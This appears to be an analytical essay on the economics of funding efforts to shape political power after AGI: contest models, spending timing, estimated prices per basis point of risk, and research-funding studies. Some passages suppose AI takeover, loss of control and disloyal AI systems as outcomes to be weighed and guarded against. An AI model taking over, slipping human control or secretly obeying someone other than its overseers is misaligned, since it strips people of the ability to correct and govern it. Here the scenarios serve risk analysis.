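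Political outcomes often depend on crossing a threshold. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* gives the example of a bill that needs a majority. If everyone knew how each legislator would vote, winning over one more would be worthless unless that vote changed the result. Real campaigners don't know the exact count, so each vote has some chance of being decisive. That chance is highest when the two sides are close, whereas in a logarithmic model the first dollars have the highest return.

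Returns can also increase at first because people learn and specialise. In a comment on *A cause can be too neglected*, Pablo Stafforini quotes the researcher Caspar Oesterheld making this point. Companies in a competitive market have a strong incentive to grow until they have used up these gains, because lower costs let them undercut rivals. Charities lack that incentive, as *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues, because donors don't reliably move money to the charities that would gain most from expanding. A charity can therefore stay below its most useful size for years. A donor who finds such a charity should probably fund it up to a working size before giving to another.

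Other work is neglected because it is unpromising. To an outsider, a problem that donors have examined and rejected looks just like an overlooked opportunity, because both have little money. If all donors were well informed and shared the same values, they would keep moving money until the last dollar did equal good in every field they funded. A field with $1 billion would then have a k 100 times as high as a field with $10 million.

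A $10 million grant would do more good in the larger field, because a grant that size uses up the smaller field's best opportunities. It would be worth 0.995 times the smaller field's k in the larger field and 0.693 times that k in the smaller one.

Real donors are less informed than that and disagree about values, so neglect is still some evidence of an opportunity. It is stronger evidence when the funder knows that others stayed away for reasons unrelated to merit. For example, if political work is short of money because Anthropic's pledged shares can't pay for it, the shortage is only weak evidence about whether the work would succeed.

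AI safety may be shorter of people than of money. The Counterfactual, a newsletter, estimates that the field has 30 to 60 grantmakers, and reports that three investigators at Coefficient Giving handled $140 million in technical safety grants in one year. In PierreChuzeville's scenario, the field is offered about $20 billion more between 2028 and 2032 than it can responsibly spend.

A shortage of people can be just as severe in a neglected field. If only five people can do the work, doubling the money mostly raises their pay. A funder can train more people or hire them from elsewhere, but both are slow or expensive. The Counterfactual suggests recruiting senior researchers from AI companies at their current pay, which it puts at $500,000 to $1 million a year for most of them. At that pay, $10 million buys 10 to 20 researcher-years.

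The newsletter argues that media and political campaigns could absorb billions almost immediately, because advertising agencies, film studios and lobbyists already exist. The money could therefore be spent quickly, but not necessarily effectively. The newsletter's own example, a documentary about AI by an Oscar-winning director, sold roughly 64,000 cinema tickets.

Finally, another funder might have paid anyway. Donny Feng treats this as a separate argument for neglected work, since duplication is less likely if an area that attracts little money now also attracts little later, as it may. Suppose there is a 75% chance that another donor would have made the same $1 million grant. The funder's direct contribution is then worth only $250,000 on average. But in those cases the other donor still has $1 million to spend. If it goes to work 80% as good, the funder's grant indirectly adds another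 $600,000 of value on average. If it goes to something unrelated to power after AGI, the grant adds nothing to the political result beyond the direct $250,000.

A grant can also attract money by showing that an area is worth funding. Cotton-Barratt assumes for simplicity that other funders don't react, and says this could be wrong in either direction.

### Spending against an opponent

Funders of political work, unlike funders of mathematics, may face opponents such as companies and governments that hire lobbyists. Economists use contest functions to model fights in which each side's spending hurts the other. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya list lawsuits, wars and political campaigns among the applications in a 2012 article.

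In the simplest version, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its effort. If the funder spends x and the opponent spends y, the funder's chance is

p = x/(x + y)

If the funder doubles its budget from $10 million to $20 million against an opponent who spends $100 million, its chance of winning rises from 9.1% to 16.7%. If the opponent also doubles its spending, to $200 million, the funder's chance falls back to 9.1%.

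An extra dollar does more for the side that is behind. If the other side spends $100 million, the first $10 million raises the chance of winning by 9.1 percentage points, while going from $90 million to $100 million raises it by only 2.6. So a small funder may be able to shift the odds quite cheaply but would still be far from an even chance, which takes the full $100 million.

A self-interested opponent usually won't match every increase. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) restates the standard result that when each side chooses its best response to the other, the side that values winning more spends at least as much as the other. Suppose a proposed law would cost a company $900 million, and a donor values the law at $100 million. The company spends $81 million, the donor spends $9 million, and the donor has a 10% chance of winning.

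If the donor then raises spending to $20 million, the company's best response is to spend about $114 million, well short of the $180 million needed to restore the old odds. The donor's chance rises to about 15%. It would have reached 20% if the company had not changed its spending, so the company's response cancels about half the gain.

Winning a struggle over AGI could be worth far more than $900 million to a company or a government. The more directly a grant threatens an opponent's future control, the more reason that opponent has to spend against it.

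A small funder can still match a larger opponent if its dollars are more effective. If each of its dollars has five times the effect, $20 million matches the opponent's $100 million. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) models this by letting the cost of effort differ between rivals. When two rivals compete for the same prize under otherwise equal conditions, the one with the lower cost is more likely to win.

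Public support might provide such an advantage, because volunteers and voters do work that the other side has to pay for. The Counterfactual reports that 73% of Americans favour safety mandates for AI. But it also cites a Yale youth poll from spring 2026 in which AI ranked near the bottom of 30 issues voters cared about, so most of that support may not yet lead people to volunteer or vote over AI.

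The results also depend on how strongly spending decides the contest. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) uses a general version of Tullock's formula with an exponent r, which makes the funder's chance of winning xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ). As r rises, luck matters less and the bigger spender becomes more likely to win.

| Funder's spending against $100 million | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
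|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 24% | 9.1% | 3.1% |
| $20 million | 31% | 16.7% | 8.2% |
| $100 million | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every version in the table depends only on the ratio between the two budgets. In 1989, the economist Jack Hirshleifer objected that the difference between them might matter instead, and showed that this changes the results significantly. In a common formula based on the difference, an extra dollar has the most effect when the two budgets are equal. A funder who is $90 million behind would then gain much less from an extra $10 million than one who is level with the opponent, which is the opposite of what Tullock's formula implies.

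Real spending totals are hard to use in either formula. The Counterfactual says the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, spent $310,000. From these totals, Tullock's formula gives the group a 0.3% chance of winning. But the industry spread its money over many issues, other groups also lobby for safety, and some industry lobbying may not conflict with safety rules. A funder would need to know what each side spent on the same decision.

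If nobody opposes the funder, Tullock's formula gives a 100% chance of winning for any spending above zero. That is too high, since a proposal can fail through indifference, but unopposed proposals are still much cheaper to promote. For example, a technical clause about who can change an AI system's instructions might pass quietly if no company objects. Companies may stay silent because they don't expect the clause to bind them, in which case winning is cheap but achieves little. They may also stay silent because they missed its importance, which gives the funder a real opportunity until somebody notices.

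### Spending now or later

A funder who waits can earn interest and learn more, but may miss the moment when money would have helped. Cotton-Barratt analyzes this choice for a sole funder of research. Spending a dollar now slightly raises the chance of having a solution this year, and saving it earns a year's interest. As total spending grows, each additional dollar raises that chance by less, so at some point saving becomes better.

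Assuming 3% interest and a roughly even chance of success before spending grows a thousandfold, he estimates that the funder should start saving after spending a total of about twice a solution's annual benefit. For a solution worth $50 million a year, that would be about $100 million.

When other people are also funding the work, an extra dollar often just brings the solution forward. In a field that spends $100 million a year, an extra $10 million brings it forward by about five weeks. For nuclear fusion even a small speed-up could be valuable, and Cotton-Barratt estimates a return of about $22 for each dollar of research. But a plan for preventing an AGI coup has to be ready before someone attempts one. If the plan is equally likely to arrive at any time over a ten-year period and the attempt comes during that period, finishing the plan five weeks sooner has only about a 1% chance of making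 the difference.

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model in 2022 to work out how quickly funders should spend on making AGI go well. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides it each year between research, influence and savings. Research improves people's ability to make AGI safe if they control its development. Influence gives them more of that control, through personal connections or laws.

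The user supplies a forecast of when AGI will arrive and estimates of how hard safety is, how fast savings grow, and how quickly returns to spending diminish. Research can become outdated, and influence can become more expensive as others compete for it. The user can also include a "fire alarm", a period shortly before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can spend the remaining money. The model then finds the yearly spending that gives the best chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates.

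Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. They got the highest rate by assuming that safety is hard and that AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2030. If safety is hard but AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2050, the best rate for the rest of the 2020s was about 6.5%. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule improved the result by 39% in the most favourable case and by less than 2% in the least favourable.

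A reviewer who liked the general approach found mistakes he thought were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of spending after the fire alarm depended on whether the user counted money in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that this error didn't affect the main results, which assumed no spending after the alarm, but he hadn't yet checked all the other criticisms.

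The reviewer also questioned the assumption of a single funder. A donor with only part of the money has to predict how other donors and the AI companies will respond. Cook thought the assumption was accurate enough for AI safety, where donors share a goal, but it is a poor fit for a struggle over political power.

The model's inputs are also out of date. Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation as one of the important funders, and FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The bankruptcy is a reason to spend sooner, since money a donor saves can be lost. AI fortunes have also grown recently, which is a reason not to rely on a spending rate from 2022, when the field expected much less money.

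### The 2026 case for seeding projects early

In PierreChuzeville's scenario, yearly funding for AI safety rises almost 17-fold between 2027 and 2028. In 2026, some people in AI safety argued that small donors should therefore spend their money before the large donors arrive.

If large donors will fund a field anyway, an early grant does much more than a later one only if the work has to be ready before they arrive, or if the grant changes what they fund. Suppose the benefit is k times the natural logarithm of total funding. Adding $1 million to a field that has received $1 million then gives 0.693k, while waiting until the field has $100 million reduces the benefit to about 0.01k. But if large donors will add $100 million whatever happens, the early grant leaves the field with $102 million instead of $101 million, which is also worth only about 0.01k.

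Supporters of early giving think both are likely. Elections will happen and new laws will pass whether or not the money has arrived, and researchers and advocacy groups need years to build skills and earn trust. Large donors also tend to expand organisations that already exist, so the people who start organisations now influence which ones large donors can fund later. Small donors can also move faster. Supporters say that good projects often wait three to six months for an answer from large funders, who tend to avoid political work that could damage their reputations.

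Crediting a seed grant with all the money it later attracts overstates its effect if that money would otherwise have funded something else useful. Suppose $200,000 starts an organisation that has a 10% chance of later attracting $20 million from a donor who would otherwise have spent it elsewhere. On average, the grant redirects $2 million. If the new organisation does 10% more good per dollar than the alternative, the grant has added the equivalent of $200,000, which is what it cost. If the organisation does twice as much good per dollar, the grant has added the equivalent of $2 million.

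The same arithmetic applies when a seed grant goes to the wrong organisation. Early donors know less about which projects will work, and an organisation with a head start may attract money because it is established rather than because it is good. If it does 10% less good per dollar than the alternative, the seed grant has done $200,000 worth of damage, in addition to using up the grant money itself.

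Supporters answer that small donors should back many different approaches. That works if the large donors can tell which ones have succeeded, because the failures then cost little more than their seed grants. If the large donors fund whichever organisations already exist, starting ten organisations leads them to expand more failures as well as more successes.

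## Estimates of the price of changing the odds

To turn any of those models into a budget, a funder needs to know how much it costs to move the odds by one basis point. Nobody has measured that cost for a political outcome. The closest published figures are for existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. They range from $1 million to more than $20 billion per basis point. Most date from before 2025, and nearly all are personal judgements.

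### Why the price is a guess

Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), written a few years before it was published, compares ten ways of working out what a donor should pay to reduce existential risk. A randomised trial, the best method in medicine, is impossible here because it would need many copies of the world, some with the grant and some without.

Dividing the credit would be even harder. If a success needed all three of its donors, each could claim full credit, and the claims would add up to three times the actual success. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this overcounting by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. But calculating it would require knowing what would have happened with every possible combination of donors.

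A trial could test a more immediate outcome, such as whether lobbying gets a law passed. Sempere thinks this fails in practice because there are too few comparable projects. He also considers natural experiments, which compare similar people separated by an arbitrary cut-off, such as the last applicants a fellowship accepted and the first it rejected. He thinks such studies are unlikely, and even a good one would show only that the fellowship helped people's careers.

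The remaining method relies on judgement. An evaluator breaks a project into steps, guesses the chance of success at each one and multiplies them. Suppose a $5 million project has a 20% chance of reaching the right officials. If it reaches them, there is a 10% chance that they adopt its rule, and an adopted rule has a 50% chance of surviving the next government. If the rule would cut the risk by one percentage point, the project reduces the risk by an expected one basis point for $5 million. But if all three guesses are double the true values, the price per basis point is $40 million. Sempere warns that evaluators who push this method far enough may stop believing their own numbers.

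He prefers to estimate intermediate results, such as research papers, and to set thresholds for quickly identifying very good and very bad projects. For the lower threshold, he divides the money available for reducing existential risk by the total risk, which gives about $5.4 million per basis point. Donors should be eager to fund projects at that price, because they could remove all the risk with the money they have.

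For the upper threshold, he imagines a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. That would cost about $30 trillion, or $3 billion per basis point. He thinks a project that costs more per basis point is probably very inefficient.

Both thresholds are prices a donor should accept, but neither is evidence that any project can change the odds at that price. Sempere comes closer to an actual price with his estimate for technical AI safety research. He guesses that the field has reduced existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points, then divides its past cost by that reduction. This gives a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with the high end almost 700 times the low end.

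### Where the published figures come from

The best-known range is $100 million to $1 billion per basis point of existential risk reduced. Linch (2022), in *.01% Fund*, proposed a fund for projects that could achieve a reduction of at least one basis point at that price. In a note added six months later, Linch called the figures "relatively off-the-cuff" and suspected the true price was higher.

Linch based the range on one unnamed project, working backwards from it to a price that seemed acceptable. Opinion about the project had moved from rejection to support within a few years, without much new evidence. The higher figures allowed for the chance that Linch was too optimistic about the project, and for money that might reach the field later. In 2021 Linch was comfortable paying $100 million for a basis point but leaned slightly against paying $1 billion, the upper end of the range.

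The proposal also counts a project's effect "assuming everything goes well". If a project has a one-in-five chance of going well and otherwise achieves nothing, the range becomes $500 million to $5 billion.

Others reached similar figures, though not always independently. William Kiely estimated that reducing extinction risk by one basis point would cost $34 million to $340 million, using a method he called wrong. He started from someone else's view that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports AI safety, do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants. One basis point of extinction risk is equivalent to 800,000 of the world's 8 billion lives. A health charity would need $3.4 billion to save that many at $4,250 each. Kiely divided that sum by 10 and by 100, so his estimate follows from the view he started with.

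SoGive, a charity evaluator, collected these and other guesses. The medians of the low, middle and high figures were $100 million, $1 billion and $5.17 billion. SoGive then proposed $1 billion, about £750 million, as a tentative standard for judging charities. Linch had warned against this, because people can mistake a widely repeated number for one that many people reached independently.

One of the highest figures comes from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), who said in an interview that the organisation had estimated a cost of about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. The estimate was for research that would speed up the response to new pathogens. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it could usefully spend a very large sum on the long-term future, and it made the estimate deliberately cautious. Cotra thought AI work was more cost-effective,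 so $20 billion is a poor guess at the price of AI work. Sempere once gave a higher figure, more than $70 billion, but he based it on the value of saving lives, not the cost of the work.

At the other extreme, a commenter on SoGive's post wrote that work on slowing AI could easily cost only $1 million per basis point. He argued that AI might end the world within a few years and that hardly anyone was funding that work. Those are reasons to expect a low price, but he gave no calculation to support $1 million rather than $10 million or $100 million.

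Another estimate comes from a study of which powerful institutions, such as the US president's executive office, would be most worth improving. Its model implies that $1 billion would reduce existential risk by about 100 basis points, or $10 million per basis point. Of the estimates, this is the closest to political work. But the study was meant to rank institutions, and one of its authors told readers to put very little weight on the absolute numbers. One reader wondered whether a figure of $100 million in the model was an annual cost for a century rather than a single payment. An annual cost would have made each basis point a hundred times as expensive.

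### From a price to a stake

In the earlier example, where the leading outcome stands at 35% and the runner-up at 30%, a funder has to shift just over 2.5 percentage points, or 250 basis points, from the leader to the runner-up. If every basis point costs the same, the stake is just over 250 times the price of one basis point.

| Estimate | Price per basis point | How its author reached it | Stake for 250 basis points |
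|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter on slowing AI | $1 million | Assertion | $250 million |
| Sempere, lower threshold | $5.4 million | All the money divided by all the risk | $1.35 billion |
| Study of institutions | $10 million | Model built on guesses | $2.5 billion |
| Kiely | $34–340 million | Assumed advantage over health charities | $8.5–85 billion |
| Linch | $100 million–1 billion | Judgement about one project, then adjusted | $25–250 billion |
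| Sempere, upper threshold | $3 billion | Largest project humanity could manage | $750 billion |
| Cotra | $20 billion | Cautious estimate for pandemic research | $5 trillion |

A typical wealthy donor acting alone could afford only the amount in the first row. The amounts in the next two rows would take a very large foundation. The stake in Linch's range is comparable to the biggest pools of AI wealth, which are mostly unsold shares.

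These sums are only indicative, partly because reducing existential risk is different from changing a political outcome. Linch's definition of existential risk includes any outcome that permanently destroys more than half of the future's potential value, which could include a lasting dictatorship. But shifting probability from a corporate autocracy to a state autocracy might change who rules without changing existential risk. Changing the political outcome could also be much easier than changing existential risk, or much harder if a government opposes the change.

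The price is also unlikely to stay constant. Suppose a field has already received $10 billion and the next $100 million buys one basis point. With logarithmic returns, 250 basis points would cost about $110 billion, compared with $25 billion at a constant price. If the field had received only $1 billion, they would cost more than all the money in the world. A commenter on Linch's proposal noted that at $1 billion per basis point, one percentage point would cost $100 billion, probably more than the whole movement had. Linch replied that the first $10 billion might buy much more per dollar than the next billion, that more money would probably arrive, and that if it didn't, donors could choose not to scale projects up. That is reasonable for a donor who wants the best value, but a funder who needs all 250 basis points has to keep paying even as the price rises.

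### What a basis point is worth

In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated how effective a project must be to compete with other charity. It counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years and assumed that the population would stay near today's level or rise slightly. On those assumptions, a project does ten times as much good as distributing mosquito nets if it removes about 1.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars. That is $667 million per basis point, or about $167 billion for 250 basis points.

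The group tested this bar on twelve invented projects. The most conservative had a 20% chance of having any effect and, if it did, a 45% chance that the effect would be harmful. On average, it reduced risk by about 0.2 basis points per billion dollars, a cost of $5 billion per basis point. For a donor even mildly averse to causing harm, projects this likely to backfire were worse than doing nothing. Political work may well carry a similar risk of backfiring.

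In his review, Sempere attributes a much lower estimate, $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, to another Rethink Priorities model. But the inputs he quotes are $8 billion to $20 billion for a 0.6% reduction in risk. If that means 0.6 percentage points, each basis point costs $133 million to $333 million, close to the lower part of Linch's range.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that many calculations exaggerate the benefit of reducing existential risk. One mistake is to assume that an action lowers the risk over humanity's whole future when it can affect only the next century or so.

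SoGive applied his reasoning to a future of 800,000 years. If the risk is the same in every century, it must be no higher than about 0.11% per century for humanity to have a one-basis-point chance of lasting that long. The philosopher Toby Ord puts this century's risk at one in six, so reaching that chance would require cutting the risk by more than 1,650 basis points in every century.

The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie modelled a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by a hundredth. With a biological risk of 2% per century, their method gives a cost of about 13 cents per year of life saved. But humanity may survive a pandemic and still die out in a later disaster. If the total risk is 20% per century, Thorstad finds the cost rises to $50. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises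 to $250, more than double his benchmark of about $100 for good health charities.

The third mistake concerns population. Some longtermists illustrate the stakes with 50 quadrillion future lives, but Thorstad cites a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates stay low. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point would save five trillion lives in expectation on the first figure and at most three million on the second. At $5,000 a life, a donor should be willing to spend $25 quadrillion on that reduction in the first case and at most $15 billion in the second.

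He also revised Tarsney's model so that settlers need a thousand years to develop each new planet before moving on. The break-even rate then falls almost tenfold, from 0.0135% a year to 0.00145%.

Thorstad's corrections mostly change the value of a basis point, not its cost. If the biological programme affects only this century, it removes two basis points for $250 billion, or $125 billion each, whether or not anyone is alive a million years later. So the criticism is most damaging to prices derived from the value of the far future. Rethink Priorities' bar is largely unaffected because it counts only the next few generations.

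The result also depends heavily on the assumption that risk is constant from century to century. If humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be nearly safe afterwards, reducing this century's risk by one basis point reduces the total risk by almost as much. Thorstad mostly sets that possibility aside. Anyone who expects AGI to permanently settle who holds power has some reason to take it seriously, although a lasting regime could still destroy itself.

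Other dangers can also change the cost of reducing the risk of a coup. Suppose that if people keep control of their AI systems, there is a 4% chance of a corporate coup, and that a grant would eliminate this chance. If AI systems have a 10% chance of taking over first, the grant reduces the overall risk of a coup by 360 basis points. If they have a 75% chance, it reduces the risk by 100 basis points, so each basis point costs 3.6 times as much.

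### What society should pay

Economists have asked how much a whole society should spend on AI safety. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

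In Jones's model, a person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption. He first tries an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180 years, which gives spending of 1.8% of GDP.

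The full model uses a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even with no concern for future generations. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the best level of spending averaged above 8% of GDP and was at least 1% in most cases. Spending nothing was best mainly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

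The recommended spending of 15.8% of GDP looks too high under the assumptions in Jones's March 2025 draft. Removing all of the avoidable risk, which is half a percentage point, is worth $50,000 a person, or about 6% of GDP a year for ten years. The recommended spending is more than twice that and would remove only about two-thirds of the avoidable risk. The model seems to compare spending over one ten-year period with the value of a life measured in single years of consumption.

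With cost and benefit in the same units, the first dollar spent would bring a benefit of roughly 40 cents in the baseline case. If spending a year's GDP removed 99% of the avoidable risk instead of half, the first dollar would bring about $2.70.

The answer depends on how effectively spending reduces risk, which Jones assumes rather than measures. In his baseline, spending a year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, removes 25 basis points of risk. That is more than $1 trillion per basis point, over 50 times Cotra's cautious figure. He also tries much higher and lower values for effectiveness, because nobody knows the right one.

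Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study a benevolent planner who decides for all humanity. They assume that transformative AI will take over the important decisions and that people won't be able to reverse this. If the AI's goals match ours, the economy grows about as fast as the stock of computers and robots, a rate of 20–30% a year that they link to Moore's law. If not, humanity may die out at once, or later when the AI learns something new or gains a new ability.

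They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to build the technology, unless greater wealth can make people better off without limit. In that case, enormous wealth can outweigh the risk of extinction, but the planner would still pay a lot for safety.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But a planner may be willing to pay a fortune for effective safety work even if none is available, just as a patient may be for a cure that doesn't exist. Their result shows that effective work would be worth buying, but not how much of it the next dollar would buy.

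### Paying in computing power

Two recent papers by the economist Li Gan measure how much computing power safety requires. Both model a single AI company over the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats the best human experts at almost everything. The company divides its computing power between serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. Both papers start from a 75% chance of losing control of AI if the company goes at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

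Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks who should give up compute for safety research. At full speed, safety research gets 5% of compute. A regulator may raise that share as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If the regulator takes the compute from customers and gives most of it to safety research early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Early work helps more because its results protect every later model.

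The other paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), examines whether a regulator can keep the monthly risk below a ceiling while delaying progress by no more than a year. In its example, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety work. If all the computing power goes to safety research, halving the danger takes 2.9 months, and the almost six halvings needed to reach the ceiling take about 17 months. Development can last at most 30 months, so no policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

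If safety research is somewhat more productive than that minimum, one way to keep them is to put everything into safety first and then follow the planned development schedule a year late. By then the company's computing power has quadrupled, so the schedule takes an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of five years' worth of services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

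These very large reductions depend on an assumption about how productive safety research is. Gan set that productivity to fit the AI Futures Project's judgement that a more careful approach would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, and treated that approach as a year's pause. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The models also give no cost in dollars.

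A modest funder couldn't buy such a policy but might help get it adopted. Suppose a $100 million campaign raised the chance of adopting the rule from the first paper by one percentage point. If the rule cuts the risk by 24 points, the campaign removes 24 basis points of risk at about $4 million each, or about $9 million each if the rule cuts it by only 11 points. Those prices are near the low end of the table, but they depend on a campaign effect invented for the example.

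### Probabilities of the outcomes themselves

The stake also depends on how far apart the leading outcomes are in probability, and published estimates cover only a small part of that question. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Gan uses probabilities of 75% and 25% for loss of control. Neither paper gives a probability for rule by a company or small group, one dominant state, power shared among democracies, or a gradual loss of human influence.

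Even so, if we assume that exactly one of the five outcomes will happen, the estimates for AI takeover limit the probabilities of the other four. If takeover has a 75% chance, the runner-up can have at most 25%. To change the favourite, a funder would have to shift more than 25 percentage points, or 2,500 basis points, from takeover to the runner-up. On Linch's range, that would cost $250 billion to $2.5 trillion.

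If takeover has a 25% chance, it could be only narrowly ahead. If the other four outcomes were equally likely, each would have an 18.75% chance, and shifting just over 3.1 points from takeover to one of them would put that outcome ahead. That would cost about $31 billion to $313 billion, using the same range. If takeover has a 10% chance, it can't be the most likely outcome, because at least one of the other four must have a chance of 22.5% or more. Which outcome is ahead, and how much it would take to overtake it, can't be determined from the survey.

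## Studies of whether research funding changes what gets discovered

Nobody has measured the price of a basis point, but economists have studied earlier stages, such as how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topic and how many patents follow an extra grant. Most of the best studies concern medicine because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of research, keeps detailed records of its applicants and grants.

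### Moving a scientist to a new topic

Scientists usually propose their own projects to the NIH, but the agency also runs competitions for research on specific topics. Some set aside $2–3 million for a topic as narrow as children's brain tumours. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies. Myers measured how similar each competition's topic was to a scientist's earlier work, then looked at who entered. If scientists enter competitions far from their earlier work only when the prize is large, their choices can be used to estimate how much money makes up for a given distance.

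Getting scientists to change direction takes a lot of money. In a summary of the work, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to accept a 30% change in their research, which is a common amount of change in his data. No common NIH grant is that large. The $4 million is an expected value, so a scientist with a one-in-five chance of winning would need a $20 million award. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the cost of a smaller change. Shifting a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a qualitatively small difference, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

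Money had much less effect on whether scientists pursued a competition than the similarity between its topic and their existing work. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). A prize for research on checks and balances after AGI would therefore mostly attract people already close to the subject. Attracting them would take less money, but the prize would also change less, since some of them would have done similar work anyway.

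Myers also checked whether winners did different work by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the competition's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. Unlike the subsidy in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a competition worth $2–3 million is far too small to redirect a field permanently. The fading would matter to a funder who expects AGI in twenty years, but might not to one who expects it within five.

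Targeted grants may still be worth the money. Myers found that they may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the cost of switching. Medical researchers are also unusually hard to move to new topics, since they train for years in one specialty and run laboratories equipped for it. A young lawyer or programmer with no settled specialty should cost less to move. At the AI company salaries quoted earlier, $4 million would pay a senior researcher for four to eight years, though an NIH grant also has to cover staff and equipment.

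Job security may help too. *Off the beaten path*, a study of scientists who enter new fields, found no relation between research funding and entering one, but scientists were more likely to do so with each promotion. These are correlations, and people who like new topics may get promoted more. Still, a funder who wants a new direction might do better to offer five-year jobs than one-year grants.

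### What an extra grant produces

It is hard to tell what research money achieves because funders try to put it where discoveries are coming anyway. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* by using a quirk in the NIH's rules. Each NIH institute ranks its applications by score and funds them in order until the money runs out, so the applications just above the cutoff are nearly the same quality as those just below it. By chance, some research areas have more of their borderline applications above the cutoff than others do. An area with ten borderline applications would win about five grants on average, so if it wins seven, two of them are a windfall.

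Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls to estimate that an extra $10 million for a research area led private companies to take out 2.7 more patents. They counted all the related patents they could identify, including those that didn't cite NIH-funded work. If public money had only replaced research that companies would have paid for themselves, this total would not have risen.

This is good evidence that additional research money still produces results, because it comes from projects that narrowly won or lost funding. However, half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was for. That is fine for a government that wants better medicine in general, but a donor trying to influence politics cares who uses the results. For example, a method for checking whom an AI system really obeys could help either a parliament or an autocrat catch a disloyal system.

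### Crowded and uncrowded fields

Azoulay and colleagues' estimate doesn't show whether small fields give funders better returns than large ones. Genetics offers a closer comparison. In *Academic Bubbles*, Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026) studied 857,025 papers on human genes published between 1980 and 2018. To judge a gene's importance separately from its popularity, they counted the diseases linked to it in large surveys that scan the whole genome, and so don't depend on which genes scientists already find interesting.

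Only 23% of the papers were on less-studied genes, meaning those with fewer earlier papers than the median. These papers received about 0.2 fewer citations a year than papers on well-studied genes of similar importance. That is about 7% of the average paper's 2.85 citations a year, so scientists who move to less-studied genes lose some reputation. Senior scientists and the NIH's own staff, whose careers depend less on citations, were more willing to work on these genes.

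A second estimate from the same study looks much too large. Genes with a counterpart in mice are easier to study, so Lowery and colleagues used whether a gene has one to isolate the effect of popularity. By this method, working on a less-studied gene reduces a paper's citations by 7 to 11 a year, which is more than the average paper receives. But having a mouse counterpart changes a gene's chance of being less studied by only about 1.5 percentage points, so the method greatly magnifies any other advantage such genes have. If mouse experiments improved papers enough to add 0.16 citations a year, that alone would produce the estimate of 11.

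Papers about the crowded genes received more citations from clinical studies but fewer from company patents, so whether those genes were more useful depends on the measure. The patent result deserves less weight because patent citations are so rare, at about one a year for every thousand papers. Neither measure gives a return per dollar.

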